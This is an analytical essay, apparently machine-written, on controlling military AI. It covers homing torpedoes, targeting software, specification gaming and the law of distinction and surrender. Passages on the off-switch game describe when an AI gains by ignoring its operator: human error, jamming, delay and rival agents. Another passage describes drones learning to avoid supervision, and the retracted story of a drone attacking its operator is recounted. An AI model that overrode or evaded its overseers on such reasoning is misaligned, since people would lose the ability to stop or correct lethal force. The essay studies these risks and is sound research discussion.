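# Can military AI systems be controlled if they do not understand the purpose and ethics of their missions?

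## What does it mean for a military AI system to lack understanding of its mission?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to steer missiles, recognise vehicles in video, rank possible targets and, more recently, help draft plans. Some of this software only advises people, while some runs inside autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Most autonomous weapons are narrow systems that engineers built for one task or a few, such as finding radar transmitters of a certain type and flying into them. They have no model of the wider mission, including why a commander wants the radar destroyed or what would make destroying it a crime.

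People disagree about whether a military AI system must understand its mission to be controlled. Some critics hold that nobody can properly supervise or constrain a weapon that does not understand what its task is for. Defenders of narrow weapons answer that a machine with one simple task is predictable, and that people can supply the purpose. Both sides use "understanding" and "control" to mean several different things, which makes the dispute needlessly hard to follow.

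### A torpedo that steered toward noise

The problem predates the digital computer. In 1943 the US Navy introduced the Mark 24, nicknamed Fido, an anti-submarine torpedo dropped from aircraft. In *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons*, an interview with the international lawyer Nehal Bhuta, Fleming (2025) cites it as an early example of a weapon that identifies and attacks targets automatically.

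The Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946* explains how the torpedo worked. Four hydrophones (underwater microphones) sat around its middle, on the left, right, top and bottom. The body blocked sound from the far side, so a propeller to the left gave a stronger signal on the left. A circuit subtracted one signal from the other and turned the rudder toward the louder side, by an angle proportional to the difference. A second circuit did the same for up and down. Apart from its own depth and pitch, the torpedo represented only these differences in sound, and no part of the circuit stood for "submarine" or "enemy".

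Test engineers saw the consequence of this lack of understanding early, when a prototype homing torpedo turned toward a distant fishing boat and disappeared. Tom Pelick, a torpedo engineer who told the story for the Naval Submarine League, says a fisherman found it on the seabed after the war with its homing system still working.

The Navy's remedy was to restrict how the torpedo operated and when it was used. The designers set a ceiling at about 40 feet, above which the depth control took over from the homing circuit, so that the torpedo would not attack ships. This rule was crude, and it also kept the torpedo from attacking surfaced submarines. Allied aircraft did not drop homing torpedoes while working alongside surface escorts. Things still went wrong now and then, and one torpedo chased HMS Biter, a British ship. But the weapon did its job, even though only the people who designed it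 and decided when to drop it understood its mission. It sank its first U-boat on 14 May 1943, and the League's history credits it with 37 submarines in all. Pelick's figures are higher, at 68 sinkings from 346 attacks.

### Four kinds of system

The Mark 24 is a homing munition, the first of four kinds of system to distinguish. A homing munition represents a signal and the direction it comes from, and a person has already picked the target. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) gives the example of the Wren, a German torpedo from the same war. A submarine crew found a ship and fired at it, and the torpedo's seeker, which switched on after 400 metres, only corrected the aim. Lipton (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that Scharre has compared such weapons to a police dog set on a particular suspect.

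Later homing munitions have more complex controllers. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, 2016) describes the Meteor, an air-to-air missile whose controller combines a mathematical model of the world with a "value function", a formula that scores possible actions by how well they serve the goal. The controller works out the quickest and most fuel-efficient route to the target. Engineers call these data structures beliefs, desires and intentions, but those terms overstate what they are. The goal in the Meteor's value function is to hit an aircraft, and nothing in the software represents what the hit is supposed to achieve.

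An autonomous weapon with a target profile looks for anything that fits a description, in sensor terms, of what it may attack. The crudest example is the landmine, which Boulanin reduces to a single rule that it detonates if the weight on it lies between two values. The Israeli Harpy flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives on enemy radars. The person who launches such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish news site Anews explained in November 2026. Boulanin found ten years ago that target-recognition software in existing weapons coped only with large, well-defined objects, in good weather and uncluttered surroundings. Those limits are loosening, and Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, expects machine learning to let weapons handle more kinds of target in more kinds of place, though they would still only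 be recognising objects.

The line between a homing munition and an autonomous weapon is thin, and diplomats have spent years on it. In September 2026, a group of government experts that meets under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons settled on a working description of autonomous weapons. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained that a weapon is autonomous if it finds its own targets within a class of objects, but not if the people planning the attack have picked out a particular formation. He added that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever purpose its designers had for it. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to a later United Nations transcript.

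"Autonomous" refers to who or what picks the individual target, not to how intelligent the system is. Some writers have wanted the word to imply intelligence too. Just Security, an online law journal, describes the option of reserving it for systems with a higher degree of reasoning, but notes that the US definition, which includes simple weapons like the Harpy, is clearer. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), from the think tank where Scharre then worked, compares an autonomous weapon to the computer Deep Blue, which played chess on its own without being aware of anything.

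A decision-support system, the third kind, proposes or ranks targets or actions for a person to approve, and applies no force itself. It represents a pattern in data. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a policy institute, describes two such systems that the Israeli military has used. Lavender gave tens of thousands of Palestinian men a probability score based on surveillance records, and Gospel recommended infrastructure to strike. Such software draws on far more facts than any torpedo, but a man's score does not describe what killing him would achieve or who else would die.

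General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, need a different description because they can reason in words about many kinds of task. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) states that armed forces have built large language models into their workflows in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. According to *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model approved to run on classified military networks. A staff officer can give such a model the purpose of an operation in plain English, and the model can draft a plan that refers to that purpose, or act on the plan through other software. The system therefore has at least some representation of the purpose, but experiments are needed to test whether its behaviour follows that representation when it matters.

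### Loops, orders and law

Writers on these weapons classify them by the human operator's role. In Scharre and Horowitz's version, a person is "in the loop" if the machine waits for human input before it continues. A person "on the loop" watches a machine that acts by itself, and can halt it. At least 30 countries had defences of this type in 2015, such as the American Patriot, because incoming missiles leave no time to approve each shot. When the person is "out of the loop", as with the Harpy, nobody can intervene. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) points out that US policy does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does.

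Armies have long had ways of telling subordinates what they may do and why. Rules of engagement are a force's own orders on when and how its members may use force. Commander's intent is a short statement of what an operation is for, which subordinates fall back on when the plan no longer fits. Suppose a captain is ordered to hold a bridge. If the intent statement explains that the bridge must stay open for refugees, the captain will act differently when refugees appear than if given only the order. Boulanin quotes a definition under which a truly autonomous system "is capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". A target profile cannot express intent. The specification gap is the difference between the goal a system received and what its commander wanted.

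International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, overrides these orders. Three of its duties come up constantly. Distinction requires attackers to direct force at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The duty of precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians.

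### What "control" covers, and what is missing

Control over a weapon can mean that it does what the commander intended, that people can stop or correct it, or that someone answers for what it does. A weapon can easily meet some of these conditions and not others. Nobody could call back a Mark 24 torpedo once it was in the water, but one that sank a U-boat had done what the aircrew wanted, and the Navy knew who had dropped it. Scharre and Horowitz note that the operators of an automatic missile defence may be too slow to prevent a wrong shot but can shut the system down before it fires many more. Accountability can also fail when the other two conditions are met. Bhuta warns in Fleming's interview that responsibility for a biased targeting system would lie somewhere between the developer and the officials who authorised it, and may be spread among so many people that no one in particular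 is held responsible. Diplomats use the term "meaningful human control", which has various definitions, for the standard that people must keep enough influence over the use of force to direct it and answer for it.

A military AI system can lack facts about its situation, the purpose of its mission, or a grasp of the ethical reasons that bear on it. Suppose a commander sends a loitering weapon against an air-defence radar to open a path for a raid that night. The enemy has parked the radar beside a clinic, which the weapon's sensors do not register. The weapon lacks a fact that a better sensor or map could supply. Now suppose headquarters cancels the raid. A radio link could pass that news to the weapon, but its behaviour would not change, because it lacks the purpose of the strike: its software contains no connection between the radar and the raid. Even if the weapon's database recorded both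 the clinic and the cancelled raid, nothing would yet make the patients count as a reason to hold back. A programmer could add a rule that forbids strikes near clinics, and the weapon would follow it, but some philosophers would reply that following a rule differs from acting on the reason behind it.

Much of the public criticism concerns facts. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) identifies the core objection to autonomous weapons as their inability to tell lawful from unlawful targets reliably. Engineers may solve much of that problem. In Boulanin's 2016 example, software could recognise that a person was running but not why. This borders on a harder problem, because the reason for running distinguishes a fighter from a frightened civilian. The worry about purpose and moral reasons is more interesting because it would remain even if the sensors were perfect.

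### The argument in steps

The case that missing understanding leads to loss of control goes like this:

1. Orders are incomplete. No order, target profile or set of rules covers everything that a weapon will meet.
2. Where the orders run out, acting as the commander would have wanted takes a grasp of what the mission is for and of what would make an act wrong.
3. Narrow systems have neither.
4. Human supervisors cannot fill every gap in time.
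5. So a narrow system will sometimes do what its commander did not intend, with nobody able to correct it first. Control fails.

Premise 1 is well supported by engineering. Boulanin writes that any model simplifies the world, so there is always a risk of a situation that its programmers did not plan for. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) supports premise 4, arguing that people who supervise fast machines end up rubber-stamping their outputs because they trust the machines too much and have too little time. The neuroscientist Uri Maoz makes a related complaint about an "intention gap", which *Measure what the machine does, not what it means* (2026) summarises as the gap between what an AI system calculates and what its overseer can understand before the trigger is pulled.

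The conclusion applies only to the first two senses of control. Showing that nobody answers for the result would take a further argument, since a commander who launches a weapon knowing its limits may be answerable for what it does. The word "sometimes" also covers very different failure rates. Step 5 would be true whether one torpedo in a thousand went astray or one in three.

Some people who reject the conclusion dispute premise 1. They argue that orders will have few gaps if the job is small enough. The CNAS presentation predicted that autonomous weapons would appear first undersea, in the air or in space, where there are few civilians to misjudge, and the 40-foot ceiling on the Mark 24 likewise limited the weapon's job. Others deny premise 2. They argue that a weapon can have a fixed response to unclear cases, such as holding fire, and that what matters is whether it follows the law and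 its orders, which testers can measure without determining whether it understands them.

Premise 3 is close to true by definition, so those who object to it are in effect proposing to replace the narrow system with a general-purpose model that can understand the mission's purpose. They then need to provide evidence that the model keeps to that purpose under pressure.

Defenders of human supervision object to premise 4 on the grounds that people do most of the filling in beforehand. Sari's account of NATO targeting supports this objection. Target selection in NATO is a long process in which staff narrow down a pool of candidates, and he expects autonomous weapons to take over only some tasks near the end of it for the foreseeable future. By the time a machine matches an object to a profile, people have already made many of the choices that depend on purpose.

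The last objection is that control does not fail even if all four premises are true. Commanders do not control soldiers completely either, and Scharre and Horowitz remark that from the sling and stone until very recently, nobody could recall a projectile in flight. If control is a matter of degree, military AI systems should be compared with the soldiers and older weapons that would otherwise do the job.

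## Why might a weapon with a narrow goal be hard to control?

Testers could see the wartime torpedo go wrong when it turned toward a fishing boat, but software that compares plans and recommends the one with the highest score can go wrong while its output looks excellent. *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra* (Maoz, 2026), the Italian version of his April essay for MIT Technology Review, describes a hypothetical strike on a munitions store. The targeting system gives the strike a 92% chance of success but does not mention that it would also harm a hospital. The operator sees a military target and a high number, and so has no obvious reason to object.

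Maoz worries about this "intention gap" and thinks it makes human oversight something of an illusion. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) makes a similar case about AI-enabled weapons generally. Ordinary arithmetic can produce the same strike without the machine concealing anything, although the word "intention" suggests concealment.

### Two ways to overlook forty deaths

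In an invented example, a planning program compares two ways of hitting a munitions store. Option A has a 0.80 chance of destroying it and no expected civilian deaths. Option B has a 0.92 chance and 40 expected civilian deaths, because the blast would reach a nearby hospital. A program that maximises the chance of destroying the store picks B.

A programmer could add a penalty for civilian deaths. The score would then be p − λd, where p is the chance of success, d is the expected number of civilian deaths and λ is the penalty per death. Option A scores 0.80 whatever the penalty is, and option B scores 0.92 − 40λ. The two are level when λ = 0.12/40 = 0.003, and at any higher penalty the program picks A. That threshold is very low, since at that penalty one expected death counts the same as a loss of 0.3 percentage points in the chance of success.

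But the penalty only works if the deaths appear in the calculation:

| What the program works with | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 expected deaths, no penalty | 0.80 | 0.92 | B |
| 40 expected deaths, penalty of 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.52 | A |
| 4 expected deaths (an underestimate), penalty of 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.88 | B |
| No hospital in the data, penalty of 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.92 | B |

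A program that gives deaths no weight and a program that has no hospital in its data recommend the same strike, but they need different fixes. If the deaths are in the data but carry no weight, a programmer can raise the penalty, and even before that change a display could show the operator the figure of 40 deaths. If the hospital is missing from the data, raising the penalty by any amount changes nothing, and no display can show a number that the program never computed. Maoz's case is most disturbing if the system has the hospital in its data but leaves it out of the report, though engineers could fix that version most easily.

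Underestimating deaths is worse, because every part of the program appears to work. If the program estimates 4 deaths instead of 40, the penalty per death must exceed 0.12/4 = 0.03 to change the choice, so a commander who chose 0.01 in good faith would get option B.

Someone also has to choose the penalty. Lieber Institute's *Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem* (2025), a book review by the US Army lawyer Benjamin Zeskind, points out that reducing context to numbers would commit a force to particular criteria and weights, with effects that nobody can foresee. He says the United States has avoided doing so to keep its legal and operational flexibility. With any fixed penalty, enough military success will outweigh any number of deaths. Suppose bad weather cuts option A's chance of success to 0.30. At a penalty of 0.01, option B again scores higher, at 0.52 to 0.30.

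*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes ranking goals instead of trading them against each other. It keeps five separate scores, in order of priority: deference to people, keeping the off switch reachable, truthfulness, low impact on the world, and success at the task. Their weights are so far apart that no gain on a lower score can make up for a loss on a higher one. If the low-impact score covered the hospital, option A would beat option B at any chance of success. A weapon probably could not use this scheme unchanged, because its job is to have an impact and a strict ranking would nearly always favour doing nothing. Designers would need to set a threshold of acceptable harm, which brings back the problem of choosing a number. The low-impact score also depends on the system's model of the world, so it would presumably miss a hospital that the data left out.

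### Loopholes and unfamiliar wars

Many newer systems learn by reinforcement instead of following a formula that a programmer wrote out in full. The software tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward and shifts toward whatever earned more. This can lead to specification gaming, in which a system scores well on the goal as written by doing something its designers did not want.

The Lieber Institute review describes a learning program that beat human players at several Atari games but scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*. A player must do many things right before earning the first point in that game, and random button-pressing never got that far. Designers can help such a program by adding rewards, for instance for staying alive, but the program may then stand in a safe corner forever, collecting the survival reward and making no progress. In a hypothetical military equivalent,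 if a simulator counted destroyed vehicles by their appearance on video, a drone could raise its score by hitting burnt-out tanks that still looked like tanks.

The specification gap would exist even if everyone involved were careful, competent and honest, because no designer can write a reward that produces the right behaviour in every state of the world. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) compares the problem to the incomplete contracts that economists study, since no employer can write a contract that covers everything an employee will meet.

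A learned system can also fail because the world has changed since its training. Zeskind quotes the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who describes machine learning as a tool for predicting a future that resembles the past. A war in the South China Sea would differ from the one in Ukraine, which differs from the counter-insurgencies before it. Zeskind concludes that training data will almost always be out of date by the time a force needs it. That claim seems too strong for radar signatures, which engineers can record and update. It is much more plausible for human behaviour, such as how civilians move when they flee a town.

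A commander's intent may change daily and arrive by phone, email or written order. Even a single sentence in a call may amount to a new directive. The Lieber Institute review asks how programmers could capture that sentence, turn it into numbers and test the result before the next call. They could instead narrow the weapon's task, for example by confining it to a small area on the map, but Zeskind wonders at what point such limits defeat the purpose of having the weapon.

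Reinforcement learning also poses a risk because it requires many failures. Most of these can happen in a simulator, but errors that appear only outside it will result in real strikes on the wrong people. Zeskind endorses a precautionary rule from the book, that systems should be designed to be biased against irreversible actions when they are uncertain.

### The drone that attacked its operator

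In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a drone that attacked its operator. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023) summarized the talk for the Royal Aeronautical Society. The passage that Willison (2023) copied on 1 June describes a simulated test in which the drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a person giving the final go or no-go. In that account, training had reinforced destroying the sites as the preferred option, and the drone attacked the operator because no-go decisions interfered with doing so.

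No such test took place. Hamilton told the Society's magazine that he "misspoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment (Aviacionline, 2023). The fuller correction in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* adds that the idea came from outside the military and that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated. Hamilton maintained that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

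The story is therefore not evidence of how drones behave, but we can work out what would have to be true for it to happen. Suppose a simulator awards one point for each site destroyed, and the operator vetoes three sites in ten. Out of ten sites, an obedient drone earns 7 points, while a drone that stops the operator from vetoing sites earns 10. The score does not penalize killing the operator, just as the planner's original score did not penalize killing patients.

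Even with a badly designed score, the drone could learn to attack its operator only if the simulator included the operator as an object that a missile can hit and stopped the vetoes after a hit. If the veto is just a signal from outside the simulated world, the drone has no operator to attack.

The designers could also give the drone one point for each veto it obeys, so that it scores 10 either way. Soares and others studied corrections of this general type in 2015. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise the result by saying that such corrections can, at best, make a machine indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. An indifferent drone has no incentive to attack its operator, but it also has no incentive to protect the radio link. If obeying a veto earns more than one point, the drone can gain by provoking vetoes.

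### Why uncertainty makes a machine easier to stop

The off-switch game is an attempt to find a better incentive than indifference. It has two players, a human and a robot. The robot has one possible action, with a utility U for the human, which is a number for how good or bad the result would be. The robot has only a probability distribution over U. It can take the action at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

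Suppose U is +1 with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on average. If the robot waits, a human who knows U will allow the action if U is +1 and stop it if U is −2. So waiting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 on average.

The robot gains 0.4 by waiting, which is the expected harm that the human prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. The value of waiting is E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. This is at least max(E[U], 0), the value of the better choice between acting and switching off, and it is strictly greater whenever the robot's distribution includes both positive and negative values of U.

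A machine that is certain of the value of its action gains nothing by waiting. A conventional narrow weapon is in this position because its software does not allow for the possibility that its score might be wrong about what the commander wants. An abort order may still stop the weapon if engineers have connected the order to the firing mechanism, but the software does not treat the order as evidence that the strike was a bad idea.

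Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with too much uncertainty is useless because it cannot tell which actions are worth proposing. The drawbacks of deference also grow with the number of actions the robot must choose among, which is a real problem for a weapon over a crowded battlefield with dozens of possible targets.

### A competent human and a working link

The result assumes a human who judges well. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 refused to report a computer's warning of five American missiles as a confirmed strike because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the opposite example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where no responsible designer would put an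 off switch within the child's reach.

Suppose the human in the numerical example makes the wrong call with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.8(1 − e) − 0.4e, or 0.8 − 1.2e. This falls to 0.4, the value of acting alone, when e reaches one third. If the human errs more often than that, a machine that maximises expected utility does better by ignoring the switch.

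The machine's confidence matters just as much. If U is instead +1 with probability 0.98 and −2 with probability 0.02, acting is worth 0.94, and waiting stops being worthwhile once the human errs about 4% of the time. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon restate in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) that a robot has less incentive to defer when it is too certain of what the human wants and has reason to expect irrational decisions from that human.

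*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) gives an exact threshold for the case where the machine's beliefs about U form a bell curve with average μ and variance σ². If β is the human's irrationality, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/2β. Doubling β therefore halves the range of averages over which the machine waits.

War raises β. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) lists stress, uncertainty and organisational pressure among the things that make decisions about AI output less reliable, especially when time is short. War on the Rocks goes further, saying that keeping a human in the loop will sometimes work less well than leaving one out. If so, a machine that accurately accounted for its operator's mistakes would sometimes be right to override the operator, at least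 in terms of expected utility. Few commanders would accept that, which suggests that they want obedience for reasons other than its average results.

A competent human may also lack the relevant facts. In Maoz's scenario, the operator approves the strike whether or not there is a hospital, because the screen would look the same in both cases. The approval carries no information, so waiting for it is worth 0.4, the same as acting alone. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies cases where each side has information that the other lacks.

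In one example, a person wants an assistant program to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code is old or modern. Each is equally likely. Running old code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Running modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer, and +5 on version 2.0. If the assistant always asks first, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The best possible policy is for the assistant to run old code without asking and ask only about modern code, which raises the average to 1.75, even though it sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational person.

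Garber and colleagues prove that the machine can always defer if the human receives everything it has observed, but that partial improvements in the human's information sometimes make it best for the machine to defer less. Adding a few more fields to a targeting system operator's screen therefore does not guarantee better control.

This assumes that the weapon's question reaches the human and the answer comes back, which an enemy will try to prevent by jamming the link. Suppose the link works with probability q, and the weapon holds fire if it receives no answer. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.8q, which exceeds the 0.4 from acting alone only if q is above one half. If jamming pushes q below one half, a weapon that defers only when waiting has the higher expected value will act alone.

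Designers can take this choice away from the weapon with a fixed rule. If the weapon must hold fire when it gets no answer, people stay in control, but the enemy can disarm it by jamming. If silence counts as approval, waiting is worth 0.8q + 0.4(1 − q), which is never worse than acting alone. The enemy would then in effect decide how much supervision there was, because the weapon would appear to defer at every step but under complete jamming would attack just as if nobody had been supervising it.

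Delay has a similar effect. In the example, waiting is no longer worthwhile once the delay reduces its value by more than 0.4, perhaps because the target is driving away. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave examined such changes and found that machines can resist correction after small departures from the assumptions of a single round, a rational human and feedback that carries no penalty. Communication links also fail without enemy interference. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, cites a US Navy test in which a drone was out of human control for three minutes and capsized a tugboat.

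Even with a perfect link, weapons that would each defer to a human when operating alone may not do so when operating together. Agrawal and colleagues show this with two advertising programs that share a budget and a human manager. Each program's estimates favour its own campaign and count the other's as harmful. If the other program is off, each does slightly better by waiting for approval (0.49 against 0.48). With both running, the manager might approve only the rival campaign, so each does better by launching first, and the only stable outcome is that both launch. The problem disappears if the combined value of the two actions is the sum of their separate values. That condition fails for two drones aimed at the same radar, since destroying it twice is worth no more than once.

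*New paper*, a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises Ryan Carey's argument that the assurances of the off-switch game depend on designers getting the machine's whole probability distribution and reward function right. Carey prefers a system that obeys a shutdown command as long as one small, verified module works. This supports the case for narrow weapons, because a simple circuit that cuts power to the warhead on command is easier to verify than a model of what the commander wants. The circuit still needs a signal, so jamming remains a problem.

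### Engineering faults or hidden intentions?

One critic of Maoz agrees that there is a danger but objects to describing it in terms of intentions. The critic argues that a targeting model is a statistical system with known weaknesses, such as out-of-date data, and has no hidden objective. Testers can measure those weaknesses, the critic says, as they do for an autopilot. The critic cites the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, though the United States has not disclosed whether it used AI there, according to Arab News. The critic proposes a pipeline of small models that testers check one at a time.

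The critic is mostly right about narrow systems. Testing could find every fault in the table above. For example, testers could add a hospital to the data and see whether the program's choice changes, or compare its estimate of deaths with a careful human estimate. These tests don't require a theory about what the program "means" to do.

Tests leave two gaps. First, they measure how often a system fails only under the conditions that testers thought to include. Even under those conditions, 300 trials without an error only rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 1%, and that figure is less relevant in a new kind of war. Second, an operator cannot learn from an error rate that tonight's target is beside a hospital. Maoz's worry about what the operator can see therefore still applies if one drops the word "intention" and calls the problem a failure of reporting.

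A system with no model of its operator cannot plan ways to get around them, so Hamilton's drone is not a valid forecast for most existing weapons. A homing torpedo could hit its own side by accident, but it could not work out that doing so would prevent an abort.

Leaving out a model of the human also has a drawback. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot whose software treats the human as a random event, like lightning, that permits an action with probability p regardless of the action's value, U. If switching off is worth zero, waiting is worth p times U, which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. Such a robot has no reason to interfere with its off switch, but it also has no reason to wait for an answer, so its obedience has to come entirely from its wiring.

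A system that learns can pick up a habit of avoiding supervision even if it has no representation of a supervisor. Suppose drones in a simulator lose radio contact behind hills, so the operator's vetoes cannot reach them there. Flights behind hills will end in more strikes and more reward, so training will strengthen the tendency to fly there. Engineers can guard against some of this. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Orseau and Armstrong showed in 2016 that certain learning methods arrive at the same behaviour as they would without interruptions, provided there are limits on how often people interrupt.

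Critics say narrow weapons lack an understanding of their missions, but a system would need that kind of understanding to plan around the people supervising it. Its absence therefore gives some protection, and general-purpose models have less of it. A model that can represent the purpose of a mission can also represent the operator, the radio link and the effect of a veto.

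## Which decisions in war depend on knowing what the attack is for?

A weapon does not need to understand its mission if people have already made every decision that requires that understanding. We can identify those decisions by asking what someone must know to apply each legal test for an attack. Most of the tests come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it, but Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) point out in *Out of the Loop* that most of its rules on attacks reflect customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty.

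Some of the tests depend on what the people in front of the weapon are doing and intend to do, while others depend on the attacker's plan. A system could be good at applying the first kind but very bad at applying the second.

### Who is a lawful target?

The rule of distinction separates soldiers from civilians, but civilians can lose and regain their protection from attack. *Targeting people* (2019), by the British non-profit Article 36, explains that they lose it while they take a direct part in hostilities. A farmer who buries a bomb beside a road is a lawful target while he does it. On the usual reading, he regains his protection once he is back at work in his field.

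Soldiers can gain protection too, because the Protocol forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This covers soldiers who are in enemy hands, clearly express an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because they are unconscious or badly hurt. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The rule also covers people whom an attacker should have recognised as out of the fight, so an attacker is not automatically excused because a sensor failed to detect a wound.

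A wounded soldier who is still shooting is a target, but one who can no longer lift his rifle is not. On a thermal camera, both may appear as a warm shape on the ground beside a gun. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* tries to answer an objection that is partly about such cases, where only subtle cues separate a fighter from someone who is surrendering or already out of action. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, adds examples from street fighting. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a figure at an upstairs window may be hanging out laundry or preparing to fire.

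None of these questions is about the purpose of the attack, so a weapon could have the commander's complete plan and still be unable to tell what the child is doing.

The plan matters more when the evidence is unclear. The Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught law at the US Naval War College, interpret "doubt" as the degree of doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. They imagine software that estimates the chance that someone is a combatant, lowering it if the person has a small body and raising it if the person fires a weapon. Somebody must then choose how high the estimate has to be to allow an attack. In their account, a reasonable attacker also weighs the military value of the target and the likelihood of another chance to attack. Software might estimate a 90% chance that a man is a fighter without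 using any information about the mission, but whether 90% is enough depends partly on how important it is to the operation to stop him that night.

### Surrendering to a machine

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) grants that machines may learn to find enemy soldiers, for instance by looking for a body-sized heat signature within half a metre of a firearm's radar reflection. It is much harder for a machine to recognise that a soldier is surrendering when he drops the firearm, leaves cover and raises his hands.

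The signs of surrender vary between countries and types of unit, so even a perfect detector of raised hands would not be enough to recognise it. Sparrow therefore treats surrender as a matter of intentions. People who surrender intend to stop fighting and put themselves under enemy control. They also intend to signal this so plainly that an attacker who missed it would be negligent. If they genuinely intend to stop fighting, giving the signal is itself the surrender, much as saying "I promise" is itself a promise. From that moment, they are no longer lawful targets.

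Some surrender signals are fake. Pretending to surrender to gain an advantage is a form of perfidy, which the law forbids. A weapon that accepted every signal would be easy to defeat, since troops could put up their hands whenever it flew over and pick up their rifles when it left. But if it ignored signals from a unit that had cheated once, it might kill people who were sincerely surrendering the next time. In Sparrow's view, if no soldiers are nearby to take prisoners, people who surrendered to the machine could lawfully rejoin the fight after a reasonable time, which would make every surrender to a machine look suspicious.

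Sparrow offers three possible standards for how good the weapon must be: the actual record of soldiers in the field, the performance of soldiers who make every reasonable effort, and near perfection. If soldiers in the field missed one surrender in ten, and careful soldiers missed one in fifty, a weapon that missed one in twenty would meet only the lowest standard. That weapon should satisfy people who care only about reducing the total number of deaths, but not those who think each surrendering soldier has a right to a proper check.

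Sparrow considers several ways around the problem. A human could approve every attack, but the weapons would then lose the speed and independence from radio links that make them attractive. Designers could allow attacks only on troops who are firing, since they have plainly not surrendered. But enemy troops would soon learn to stop firing when the weapon came near, and the weapon could not attack a unit on the move. All soldiers could carry an electronic beacon that signals surrender, but militias are unlikely to have them, and a soldier who lost his beacon could not surrender.

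He thinks the most promising option is to confine these weapons to kinds of warfare where surrender is easy to recognise or does not arise. Tank crews usually surrender by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and climbing out. Submarines surface and fly a white flag, or announce their surrender by underwater telephone. Aircraft have no widely agreed way to surrender in the air.

The time between launch and impact also matters. Sparrow describes weapons as being on a tight or a long leash. A heavy torpedo, on a tight leash, may run for as long as forty minutes. If its target surrenders during that time, he calls the sinking a tragedy but not a war crime, because the person who fired it had checked. When a weapon is on a long leash, such as an underwater drone sent to hunt all military shipping across a wide area, nobody has checked whether the ship it finds has surrendered. Even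 if the overall risk is low, Sparrow argues, the duty to take precautions may be owed to the particular people on that ship, in which case a low average does not satisfy it. Launching such a weapon may also come close to breaking the ban on denying quarter, which forbids ordering that there be no survivors. That depends on whether the ban requires attackers to preserve the enemy's chance to surrender or only forbids them from denying it on purpose.

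Sparrow wrote this in 2015, when he expected robots to struggle with perception for decades. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, which weakens that part of his argument. Fake surrenders remain a problem, because a clearer image of a raised hand does not show whether the person intends to surrender.

### Soldiers read the context and still err

In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. One was shot, and the other nearly lost an eye to a ricochet. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the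 decision and was responsible for it.

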